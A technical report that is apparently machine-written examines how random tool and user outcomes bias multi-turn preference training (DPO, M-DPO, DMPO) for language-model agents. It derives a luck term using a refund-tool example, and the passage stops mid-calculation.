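# Trajectory preferences under stochastic environment transitions: separating policy quality from luck

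## How preference training scores a trajectory, and where chance enters

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps. At each step, it writes a message or calls a software tool, then reads what comes back. Preference training is a common way to improve such an agent. A person or a program compares two complete runs of the same task and marks the better one, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to behave more like the marked run. The method was developed around models that only write text, where the model produces everything being compared. An agent's run also includes events the agent did not choose, such as a payment service timing out, a customer giving a confusing answer, or a database returning an old record. Comparing two runs therefore mixes the quality of the agent's decisions with luck, and the model may learn from the luck.

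### States, actions and values

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent has to issue a refund and can use either of two tools. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is. The reliable tool always works, with a utility of 1. The fast tool has a 0.6 probability of getting the customer the money at once, with a utility of 1.5, and a 0.4 probability of something going wrong, with a utility of −3. The fast tool's expected utility is 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.3, so the reliable tool is the better choice.

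The numbers are illustrative, but the situation is plausible. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, trains a small agent in a simulated back office with thirteen tools, one of which issues refunds. One fault in the simulator is a "timeout after commit", in which the tool makes the change but reports a timeout. An agent that retried a refund after this fault could pay the customer twice.

The terms for describing such cases come from reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that earn reward over time. A state, s, is the situation in which the agent acts. An action, a, is what the agent does in that state, such as sending a message or calling a tool, and an observation is what the environment returns. For language-model agents, the state is usually the record so far. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) defines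 it as the prompt followed by every earlier action and observation. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the policy is the language model.

A transition is the step from a state and an action to the next state. It is deterministic if only one next state is possible and stochastic otherwise. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the separate roles of policy and environment with a thermostat, which controls when the heater runs but not how quickly the room warms.

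A trajectory, τ, is the full record of one run: the prompt, the agent's actions, and the observations that came back. Its probability is a product in which the agent's choices alternate with the environment's transitions:

p(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · p(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

Training changes the π factors and leaves the others as they are.

The realised return is the total reward of the trajectory that actually happened. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards if the agent follows a given policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s, averaged over whatever the environment may do next. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average from that state.

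When the agent chooses a refund tool, Q is 1 for the reliable tool and −0.3 for the fast one. If the agent picks either tool with equal probability, V is 0.35 and the advantages are +0.65 and −0.65. Every run that uses the fast tool ends at either 1.5 or −3, so someone who sees only one run never observes the −0.3.

### From comparisons to a policy

Preference training needs a rule that connects numbers such as these with a labeller's choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If R₁ and R₂ are the scores of two candidates, the labeller prefers the first with probability

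P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The link function σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two trajectories' scores into the probability that the first is preferred. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 for the first gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the difference stays the same.

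In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the Bradley-Terry model to behaviour. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, asked which clip was better, and fitted a reward function whose sum over each clip predicted the answers. Each clip's score was therefore its realised return over a short stretch. They compare the result to Elo ratings in chess. Xiong and colleagues later applied the model to whole trajectories that include tool calls. In one of their examples, the score is 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 if it is not.

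Once there is a reward function, the next job is to find a policy that does well by it. The standard objective rewards high scores and charges for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before preference training:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses that π produces. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Without the KL penalty, a policy can drift toward responses far from the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

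For several years the way to solve this was to fit the reward model first and then run reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, now known as DPO. It starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution. One can rearrange the expected reward and the penalty into a single KL divergence between π and a certain target distribution, plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the optimal policy has to be the target:

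π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, take the reference policy, boost each response according to its reward, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) does the rescaling. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes it very expensive to estimate, and for that reason the formula had been of little practical use. But it also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

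r(x,y) = β log[π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the response. Two responses to the same prompt share it, and because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, it cancels. What remains is a preference probability with no reward model in it:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β log[π_opt(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_opt(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

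DPO replaces π_opt with the policy being trained and minimises the average of −log P over the recorded pairs, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other.

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose β is 1 and there are only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, each with probability one half under the reference policy. Then Z is (e + 1)/2, about 1.86, and the optimal policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Their log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, each below the response's reward by log Z, or 0.62. Subtracting one log-ratio from the other cancels log Z and leaves exactly 1, the true difference in reward.

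Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The step is larger when the model's current scores disagree more strongly with the label, whether the disagreement comes from a real mistake in the model's ranking or from something else. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning does slightly better than DPO in controlled comparisons, but that developers of leading models still use DPO widely because it is much simpler to run.

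### What changes when tools and users reply

The single-response derivation relies on the fact that nothing further happens between the model's response and the reward. The action value of the response therefore equals its reward, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q*, and there is no difference between how good the choice was and how it turned out. Much the same is true if we treat each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a separate action. The model's choice of token may be random, but that choice fully determines the next state, which is the old text with the new token on the end.

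For an agent, some transitions are random. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the contrast. In ordinary preference-based fine-tuning, the transition to the final state has probability 1, while an agent's next state is drawn from a distribution as tool results, user messages and other feedback accumulate. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) locates the randomness more exactly. While the agent is writing, each token is still appended to the text deterministically. Randomness enters at the token that ends the turn, when a user's message or a tool's output is added to the context. An agent's run therefore consists of long deterministic stretches separated by a few random transitions, which can decide the outcome.

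Some tools add no randomness to a trajectory. Xiong and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, and they treat this case as deterministic because the interpreter's output follows from the code the model writes. They distinguish it from conversations with a human or another language model, where the reply can vary and their training loss becomes biased.

The line between policy quality and luck also depends on what the agent can see. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes the full state as the environment's condition, the interaction history and the task, with the agent receiving only observations of it. A server may be down for a definite reason, but if nothing in the agent's record reveals that reason, the failure is random from the agent's perspective, and a fair assessment of its decision has to treat it as random.

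Faults of this kind are common enough that evaluators now inject them on purpose. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses seven types meant to reflect common failures in production. Timeouts make up 30 per cent of the injected faults, server errors 25 per cent, rate limits 20 per cent and network failures 15 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent are incomplete, malformed or empty responses. Even modest fault rates per call add up over a run. In Sakib's simulator, a rate of 25 per cent per eligible tool call means that about three quarters of episodes have at least one fault.

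There is some direct evidence that such events affect what an agent learns. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which tool calls failed at random during training, returning a message that the tool was unavailable, and the agents were then tested without failures. Low failure rates made little difference. At a rate of 10 per cent, training converged more slowly and with more variance, and success on the failure-free test fell significantly. The experiment used reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs, so it doesn't show how the same failures would affect comparison labels.

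What DPO does with a whole trajectory is easier to see. The natural move is to put the trajectory's probability where the response's probability used to be. The trained policy and the reference policy face the same environment, so the transition factors in p(τ) appear both above and below the line and cancel. This leaves the log-ratio score:

score(τ) = β · Σ log[π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)]

The sum includes only the agent's own actions, so in practice the programmer masks out tokens that came from tools or users. The score therefore has no term for luck in the run, although the label it is trained to predict may depend heavily on luck. Xiong and colleagues show that fitting the score to the labels is guaranteed to produce the optimal policy only if the transitions are deterministic.

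### Four sources of randomness

"Noise" in preference data can mean several different things, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

The policy itself samples its actions, so given the same prompt twice, the agent may choose the reliable refund tool once and the fast one the next time. Training depends on this variation because without it, the two runs in a pair would contain the same decisions.

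Then the environment transitions, and the fast tool either works or fails. The agent made the same decision with the same information in both cases. If a second language model simulates the customer, its random sampling also counts as part of the environment, because the agent can't control it.

The grader, often a program that checks the final state of a database, can also make errors, such as recording a completed refund as missing. Sakib simulates this by flipping the grade of a correct result to a failure at a set rate, 10 per cent in training, while keeping the true result on file. Sakib's notation groups these flips with the tool faults as the "schedule", because both lie outside the policy, but the experiments keep them apart. The separation matters here because tool faults change what happens in a trajectory, while flipped grades only misreport the result.

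Finally, the labeller's choice is noisy, since someone who sees both results correctly graded can still pick the worse one. Bradley-Terry already allows for this, because a small lead in score gives only a small lead in probability. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the human answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is enormous. Under that assumption, the predicted preference never exceeds 95 per cent, however large the difference in score. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists noise as one of three concerns about data quality, along with differences between annotators and pairs that are hard to tell apart. Lambert describes one response to noise, a conservative version of DPO that assumes a fixed share of the labels are wrong.

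This report is about the second source of chance, the environment's transitions. Methods for handling wrong labels assume that each pair has a correct label and that the recorded label may differ from it. When chance comes from the environment, an accurate grader and a careful labeller can correctly identify which run ended better, and the label may still favor the worse decision.

### One comparison between two refunds

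In one run of the refund task, the agent uses the reliable tool and the result is worth 1. In another, it uses the fast tool, which happens to work, and the result is worth 1.5. A labeller who judges by results and makes no mistakes prefers the second run. A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers it with probability σ(0.5), or 62 per cent. If the second run is preferred, DPO makes the agent more likely to use the fast tool and less likely to use the reliable one, although the fast tool is worth −0.3 on average and the reliable one is worth 1.

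A labeller who judged the decisions in the same two runs would compare 1 with −0.3. The gap is now 1.3 in favour of the reliable tool, so a Bradley-Terry labeller would prefer it with probability 79 per cent. Both labellers apply their own standard correctly. They disagree because one judges what happened and the other judges what the agent should have done, given what it could know at the time.

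If the fast tool had failed, the two standards would have agreed, with −3 against 1 on results and −0.3 against 1 on decisions. They conflict only when the bad choice turns out well, which happens six times in ten with this tool. The training data usually contain only the two trajectories and a label showing which was preferred, so there is no way to tell from them whether the labeller was judging results or decisions.

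## Why the token-level derivation needs deterministic transitions

When a model only writes text, judging its decisions is equivalent to judging the result, because a given sequence of tokens leads to exactly one result. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) relies on this to derive the DPO loss for a sequence of actions. One line of the derivation fails if the environment picks the next state at random. Correcting that line and redoing the algebra that follows gives an exact formula for the error.

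### The derivation for text

The state is the text so far, and each token is an action that can earn a reward. The labeller's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with each response's total reward as its score. The KL penalty now applies at every step.

Let V and Q be the values under that optimal policy, with the penalties for later steps included. At each state the policy has the same form as the single-response solution, with the action value in place of the reward:

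π_opt(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( [Q(s,a) − V(s)] / β )

V(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) · exp( Q(s,a) / β )

V(s) makes the probabilities add up to one, as Z(x) did for a single response. It is a "soft" value that approaches the value of the best action as β shrinks and the reference policy's average value as β grows. Rafailov and colleagues also include the reference policy's log-probability in Q. Xiong and colleagues leave it out, which changes no result and lets Q remain the expected return after an action.

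Taking logarithms of the policy formula gives

β log[ π_opt(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The log-ratio of an action is therefore its optimal advantage, the amount the action gains or loses in expectation. This holds whether the environment is deterministic or stochastic.

The next step connects the action value to the reward. It uses the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into the reward it earns now and the value of the state it leads to:

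Q(sₜ,aₜ) = r(sₜ,aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁)

V is zero once the response has ended. Here is the line that needs deterministic transitions. The state sₜ₊₁ is the one that actually followed in the recorded trajectory, whereas an action value is an average over every state that could have followed. The general equation is

Q(sₜ,aₜ) = r(sₜ,aₜ) + E[ V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ,aₜ ].

When the model appends a token to a text, only one state can follow. The expectation over next states has a single term, so replacing it with V of the realised state introduces no error.

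What remains is bookkeeping. Solving for the reward gives r(sₜ,aₜ) = Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁). For a response of three tokens, with Qₜ short for Q(sₜ,aₜ) and Vₜ for V(sₜ), the rewards add up as follows:

r₀ + r₁ + r₂ = [Q₀ − V₁] + [Q₁ − V₂] + [Q₂ − 0]

= Q₀ + [Q₁ − V₁] + [Q₂ − V₂]

= V₀ + [Q₀ − V₀] + [Q₁ − V₁] + [Q₂ − V₂]

The second line only moves each V one bracket to the right, and the third adds and subtracts V₀. Every bracket is now an advantage, so a log-ratio can replace it. For a response of any length,

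Σ r(sₜ,aₜ) = V(s₀) + β Σ log[ π_opt(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ].

Two responses to the same prompt share V(s₀), so it cancels from the difference in returns, just as Z(x) did. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model yields the DPO loss, with the log-ratio summed over tokens.

### The same sum with random transitions

With the expectation back in place, the reward is

r(sₜ,aₜ) = Q(sₜ,aₜ) − E[ V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ,aₜ ].

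The sum no longer collapses. It subtracts the expected value of the next state, while the advantage at the next step needs the value of the state that occurred. Adding and subtracting V(sₜ₊₁) at each step repairs the pattern and leaves a remainder:

Σ r(sₜ,aₜ) = V(s₀) + β Σ log[ π_opt(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ] + Σ ( V(sₜ₊₁) − E[ V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ,aₜ ] )

For every individual trajectory, the realised return exactly equals the initial value plus the log-ratio score plus a luck term. Each part of the luck term compares the state the environment delivered with what the agent could expect after acting. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan et al., 2024) derives the same identity with the same remainder, then sets the remainder to zero because it deals with ordinary text generation.

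The refund task illustrates the three parts. Suppose that β is 1, that the reference policy picks each tool half of the time, and that after the tool replies the agent only writes a closing message, which doesn't affect the outcome. The value of the state after the tool's reply is then the utility of the outcome. The initial value is log(½e¹ + ½e^(−0.3)), or 0.55, and the optimal policy uses the reliable tool 79 per cent of the time.

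| Run | Realised return | Initial value | Log-ratio score | Luck term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable tool | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Fast tool, works | 1.5 | 0.55 | −0.85 | +1.8 |
| Fast tool, fails | −3 | 0.55 | −0.85 | −2.7 |

The two runs with the fast tool have the same score because the agent did the same thing in both. Their returns differ by 4.5, entirely because of luck. The luck term is +1.8 with probability 0.6 and −2.7 with probability 0.4, so its mean is 0.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 2.7 = 0.

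For a pair of trajectories with the same prompt, the initial value drops out and the luck terms stay:

difference in returns = difference in scores + difference in luck terms

The reliable run's score is 1.3 higher than the lucky fast run's, which is the true gap in action value. Its luck term is 1.8 lower, so its return is 0.5 lower. A labeller who judges results responds to the difference in return, but the loss includes only the difference in scores. The loss would be exact for a labeller who compared advantages, which is the regret interpretation of preference data.

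Random transitions also invalidate a second description of the log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues write it as r(sₜ,aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), the reward plus the change in value from one state to the next. This is correct for text, where the expression equals the advantage of the action and sums over a whole response to the return minus V(s₀). In a random environment, no single quantity has both properties. If the expression uses the realised next state, it still sums to the return minus V(s₀), but it depends on which transition happened to occur. The advantage depends only on the state and the action, but it no longer sums to the return minus V(s₀).

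A related proof in the paper's appendix shows that each reward function in the token setting corresponds to exactly one function Q, and it recovers the reward as Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) "under deterministic dynamics". With random transitions, one can still recover the reward from Q, but only by averaging V over the possible next states. This requires the environment's transition probabilities, which a language model's output probabilities do not provide.

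### Two turns and a tool call

Xiong and colleagues begin with the smallest agent problem that has a transition. The model receives a prompt, takes an action such as writing some code, reads one observation, and gives a final answer. They solve this backwards. Once the observation is fixed, choosing the final answer is an ordinary single-response problem, and its solution is the reference policy tilted towards high-reward answers. Let V(s₂) be the value of that solution after its KL penalty. The value of the first action is the average of V(s₂) over everything the tool might return, so it doesn't depend on which reply the tool happens to give in a particular run. The best first-turn policy tilts the reference policy according to that average.

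The tool's outcome does affect what the agent should do next, and this changes the size of the luck term. Suppose that after a failed refund the agent can either pass the case to staff, for a total utility of −1, or do nothing, for −3, and that the reference policy chooses each option half the time. With β at 1, the state after a failure is now worth log(½e⁻¹ + ½e⁻³), or −1.57, instead of −3. The action value of the fast tool rises from −0.3 to 0.27, and its luck term becomes +1.23 or −1.84. The luck term is smaller because the agent now has a way to recover, although the tool fails as often as before.

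For any number of turns, Xiong and colleagues repeat the backward step and obtain, at each turn before the last,

E[ V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ,aₜ ] = β log[ π_opt(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ] + V(sₜ).

They write η for β, and two of their intermediate equations omit the constant in front of the logarithm, which belongs there and appears in their final sum. Adding up the turns gives the return as three terms: the log-ratio score, which they label (A), the initial value (B), and the luck term (C). They note that computing (C) directly is usually not feasible. It would require both the optimal values and the environment's probabilities, and DPO became popular partly because it needs neither.

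They do bound its size. With probability at least 0.9,

|C| ≤ 4 · √( Σ σₜ² ),

where σₜ² is the variance of V(sₜ₊₁) given the state and action before it. Whatever happened earlier, the luck at each step has mean zero, so luck at different steps is uncorrelated and the variances add. If the variances are the same on every path, the bound follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its mean.

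The bound is loose for one call to the fast tool. The standard deviation is 2.2, so the bound is 8.8, but the luck term is never more than 2.7 from zero. The bound is more useful for showing how luck builds up over a long run. Sixteen random steps, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, produce a luck term with a standard deviation of 2, nearly as large as the fast tool's.

Xiong and colleagues call their loss multi-turn DPO, or M-DPO, and state that it is "only valid upon deterministic transitions", that is, when term (C) is zero. For other cases, they suggest estimating (C) with a value network and using the estimate as a margin in the loss, but leave this to future work.

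### Why cancelled probabilities and masked tokens leave the luck in

Substituting trajectory probabilities directly into the DPO loss is a quicker way to derive the same M-DPO formula. The environment still matters after the transition probabilities correctly cancel, although this derivation can give the opposite impression. The remaining ratio measures only how much more likely one policy is than the other to produce the trajectory. Given the same preceding steps, a lucky tool response is equally likely under both policies, so it can't affect the ratio. It can still affect the return, and therefore the label that the ratio is used to predict.

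Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, take this route. They describe an agent whose tool outputs and verification signals are random draws, and they include both in the probability of a trajectory. They then apply the single-response solution to the trajectory as a whole,

π_opt(τ) = π_ref(τ) · exp( R(τ)/β ) / Z,

and place no condition on the transitions.

The single-response formula gives the optimum over all possible distributions of responses. An agent can't choose freely among distributions of trajectories, because it controls only its own actions. In the refund task, with β at 1, the reference policy produces a reliable run with probability 0.5, a successful fast run with probability 0.3 and a failed fast run with probability 0.2. The formula changes these probabilities to 50.1, 49.5 and 0.4 per cent. No policy can produce that distribution, because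 the fast tool would have to work 99 per cent of the time, and it works 60 per cent of the time whatever the agent does. The best policy the agent can follow uses the fast tool in 21 per cent of runs, against about 50 per cent in the formula's target.

Masking the tool's tokens also doesn't correct for luck. Xiong and colleagues report that earlier attempts at multi-turn DPO treated the whole record as one response, including the tool's messages. The loss then includes the model's own probability for each tool output, and training raises that probability for outputs in preferred runs. After a lucky refund, the model would learn to predict "refund completed" after a call to the fast tool, which wouldn't make the tool more likely to succeed. M-DPO therefore masks the tool's tokens so that the sum includes only the agent's.

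That is the right sum, since it is the log-ratio score in the identity. But masking changes only the score, not the label. If the labeller preferred the run because the tool worked, the run is still preferred after masking, and the credit can go only to the tokens the agent wrote, including the call to the fast tool.

Randomness in the policy doesn't cause this problem. Rafailov and colleagues extend their results to diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many random steps. They treat each new version of the image as the model's action, so the action determines the next state even though the action itself is random. This doesn't work for a customer's reply or a server fault, because the agent's policy doesn't choose them.

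### When the luck term is zero

When a code interpreter's output is determined by the code, V(sₜ₊₁) always equals its expectation, so every part of the luck term is zero. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments with such an interpreter, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 77.5 to 83.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.1 to 51.2 per cent on the harder MATH set. These gains support the method when transitions are deterministic, as the theory requires, but are not evidence about agents whose tools behave randomly.

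Whether transitions are deterministic depends on the whole set-up, not just the type of tool. A program that reads the clock, draws unseeded random numbers, downloads a file or runs close to a time limit can give different outputs on different runs. An interpreter that otherwise always returns the same output for the same code meets the condition only if the program does none of these things.

Determinism is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The luck term depends on the values of states, so random variation that doesn't change those values adds nothing to it. For example, a refund service might attach an unpredictable reference number to every confirmation. The transitions are then random, but the next state has the same value whatever the number is, so the luck is zero. A fault that the agent can undo without loss also adds very little.

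Human users add luck because a customer may or may not mention that the order was a gift, which can decide whether the agent resolves the case. A simulated customer has the same effect if its replies are randomly sampled. Live web pages add luck when a price or stock level changes between two runs, and tool faults add it when they close off options or use up a limited number of attempts.

Rafailov and colleagues nevertheless name multi-turn conversation and web-browsing agents as promising uses of their results. They write that DPO on full trajectories "could learn optimal exploration behaviour". Their derivation doesn't show this, because its Bellman equation allows only one next state after each action, and a search engine or a person can respond in many ways. It might still happen in practice, and they cite early work in which trajectory-level DPO improved an agent's success rate on several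 tasks.

### Constraining visits instead of choices

In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) change the objective to build a multi-turn loss. The normalising term Z(s) depends on the state, so it does not cancel step by step when two trajectories pass through different states. Shi, Yuan and colleagues therefore seek a formulation with one constant for all states, and call the resulting method DMPO.

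The original KL penalty compares the choices that two policies make in each state. DMPO compares their occupancy measures. The occupancy measure d(s,a) records how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, with a discount factor γ that gives later visits less weight. If the penalty applies to the occupancy measure, the formal solution is

d_opt(s,a) = d_ref(s,a) · exp( r(s,a)/β ) / Z,

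and Z is now a single number. Solving for the reward gives β log[d_opt/d_ref] + β log Z. A longer trajectory would collect more copies of log Z than a shorter one, so Shi and colleagues divide each trajectory's discounted sum by its discounted length, after which the constant cancels. They then write the occupancy of each recorded step as a product of policy and transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities cancel as before.

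The final loss is the familiar log-ratio loss with a weight on each step:

φ(t,T) = (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

Here T is the length of the trajectory and t starts at zero. Earlier actions receive more weight. With four steps and γ close to 1, the weights are close to 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. A smaller γ makes the weights more equal.

DMPO's derivation needs deterministic transitions, although that assumption doesn't appear in these steps. The formal solution treats occupancies as if a policy could set each of them separately. A policy can't do this, because the number of visits to the state after a tool failure equals the number of calls to the tool times its failure rate. In the refund task, where the reward arrives with the closing message and β is 1, the solution requires the failure state to become about 90 times (e^4.5) rarer relative to the success state than it is under the reference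 policy. But every policy that uses the fast tool leaves the ratio of failures to successes at 2 to 3.

The formal solution can also fail without any randomness. The reliable tool always leads to the same closing state. Since only the closing message earns a reward, the formula multiplies the occupancy of the closing state by e¹ relative to that of the tool call that leads to it. But the agent reaches that state once for every such call, so neither occupancy can grow relative to the other. Rafailov and colleagues' derivation handles this case, so the occupancy argument adds a problem without removing the need for their assumption.

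Shi and colleagues acknowledge in a short discussion that each new state consists of the previous state, the action and the observation. This restricts which occupancies a policy can achieve, so the optimal solution may be out of reach for an arbitrary reward. They conclude that in dynamic multi-turn environments "no loss function can rigorously optimize the RL objective", and they describe DMPO as a good approximation. They also report that it outperformed other methods on simulated online shopping, elementary science experiments and household chores. Their evaluation examines noisy training trajectories, rival methods, the discount factor and trajectory length, but it doesn't isolate the effect of random transitions, so we can't tell from the results how good the approximation is when luck strongly affects the outcome.

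### What guarantees and agent papers assume

The theoretical work consistently requires deterministic transitions. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025) add a bonus to the DPO loss that encourages the model to try responses it would otherwise rarely produce. They prove that the resulting algorithm, XPO, comes close to the optimal policy after a limited number of comparisons. The proof allows a random starting state, and the algorithm doesn't need to know the transitions in advance, but the transitions must be deterministic.

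Their proof depends on the log-ratio of the optimal policy being equal to the return minus the initial value for every trajectory. With random transitions, this equality still holds on average over runs of any one policy, because the luck term has mean zero, but it fails for individual trajectories. That matters because DPO applies the logistic function to each pair of trajectories before averaging. Xie and colleagues say that without further modification they believe "the DPO objective is not suitable for stochastic dynamics". *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) likewise uses a deterministic transition function to extend DPO to multi-step problems.

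*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to fix bugs in software repositories, preferring runs whose final code passes a set of unit tests. Its method, EntroPO, adds an entropy term to the objective so that the model keeps producing varied solutions. The paper's Bellman equation includes an expectation over next states, but the lemma that turns returns into log-ratios restricts the problem to deterministic transitions, which removes the expectation. The theorem that introduces the loss refers only to "the multi-turn setting", so a reader who starts there could miss the restriction.

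Yu and colleagues justify it by saying that the code execution environment is deterministic. That is reasonable for a sealed sandbox with fixed software versions, but less so if the agent can install packages from the internet or run tests whose results depend on timing. Their 30-billion-parameter model ranked first on one version of the SWE-bench coding benchmark and fourth on another among models with public weights. As with the mathematics results, we can't infer from that success how the loss would perform with unpredictable tools. The entropy term changes how the score weights the reference policy, but it doesn't remove the effect of luck.

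In Truong and colleagues' method, luck can also affect which trajectories enter the training data. For each question, the method generates several runs with the current policy and scores them mainly by whether the final answer is correct, with small deductions for tool calls and length. It then trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring runs. If the agent made much the same decisions in all of them, the tools' random outputs will largely determine which runs score highest and lowest. The method also matches similar steps across the two runs and compares them one by one. Each matched pair takes its label from the whole trajectory, so a lucky search result late in a run can lead to every matched step before it being credited.

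*Agentic-DPO* (2026) compares individual actions instead of whole trajectories. At states from an expert's recorded runs, it pairs the expert's action with one sampled from the model being trained. The environment doesn't act between the two choices in a pair, so the loss needs no telescoping sum and no assumption about later transitions. The preferred action must still have the higher action value, which an expert's action usually does. But selecting expert runs because they ended well would let luck affect the preferences again. If an expert had used the fast refund tool and been lucky, the call to that tool would become the preferred action.

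## How chance outcomes distort what is learned

The luck term in a trajectory's return has mean zero, so averaging returns over a large enough dataset would cancel it. Preference training doesn't necessarily cancel it, because it turns each pair of returns into a choice before averaging, and this discards the size of the difference. For example, the fast refund tool beats the reliable one by 0.5 when it works and loses by 4 when it fails, but each comparison produces just one label.

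The calculations below assume that the labeller sees how two runs ended and prefers the one with the higher realised return, either every time or with the Bradley-Terry probability. Whether people label this way is an empirical question, but many automatic pipelines do so by design. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) trains agents only on a success-or-failure result that the environment returns at the end of a run. *TriPhysBench* (2026) samples complete tool-using runs and builds preference pairs mainly from whether the final answer is correct. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) compares single decisions made in the same context, but it labels each of its 1,150 pairs by how the rest of the run turned out, so random events after the decision can determine the label.

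### Error that more data removes

Suppose one policy completes a task 70 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and a program compares one independent run from each. The probability that only the better policy succeeds is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the probability that only the worse one succeeds is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. So 46 per cent of pairs have exactly one success, and in 39 per cent of those (0.18/0.46) the successful run comes from the worse policy.

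When success and failure are the only outcomes, the better policy always has the larger expected share of decisive pairs, so collecting more pairs helps. About 80 decisive pairs, or 175 pairs in all, put that share two standard errors above one half. The number needed rises quickly as the policies' success rates get closer. With success rates of 70 and 69 per cent, 49 per cent of decisive pairs favour the worse policy, and the same standard requires about 17,000 pairs in all.

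Many pipelines sample both runs from a single policy. If that policy succeeds 70 per cent of the time and makes the same decisions in every run, one run will succeed and the other fail in 42 per cent of pairs, and chance alone determines which run is labelled better. A large model can still fit these labels by learning accidental differences in wording between the two runs.

Luck doesn't necessarily matter less as agents improve. *Seeding for Success* (2025) varied the random seed in tabletop games played by agents of different strengths. In most of the games, the seed affected the result more as the players improved, partly because stronger players are less likely to waste good cards. But competitive games may be a poor guide to tool use, where much of an agent's skill lies in recovering from faults.

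Some variants of DPO try to correct for wrong labels. One is rDPO, which *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes as using the rate at which labels flip to remove the resulting bias, with a guarantee for random flips. When chance outcomes cause the flips, the rate depends on the policies being compared. It is 39 per cent for policies with success rates of 70 and 60 per cent, but about 1 per cent for policies with success rates of 90 and 10 per cent. Protection against noise can also lower performance when there is little noise. In one comparison in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), plain DPO scored 55.0 on clean labels and a robust variant scored 35.3. At the lower of two noise levels, plain DPO scored 45.0 and the robust variant 63.9.

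Repeated training can make sampling error worse. *TPMM-DPO* warns that when each round's model becomes the reference for the next, errors from noisy labels can accumulate. Later rounds then need new data to undo what the model learned from bad luck in earlier ones.

### Win rates and expected returns

The refund task has a problem that no amount of data removes. Let P be the share of comparisons that the fast tool wins against the reliable one. With a Bradley-Terry labeller,

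P = 0.6 · σ(0.5) + 0.4 · σ(−4) = 0.6 × 0.622 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.381.

A labeller who compared expected returns would choose the fast tool only 21 per cent of the time, because its expected return is 1.3 lower. The fast tool still loses most comparisons, but it wins far more often than it should.

Now multiply every utility by ten. The fast tool remains the worse choice, by 13 instead of 1.3, but

P = 0.6 · σ(5) + 0.4 · σ(−40) = 0.596.

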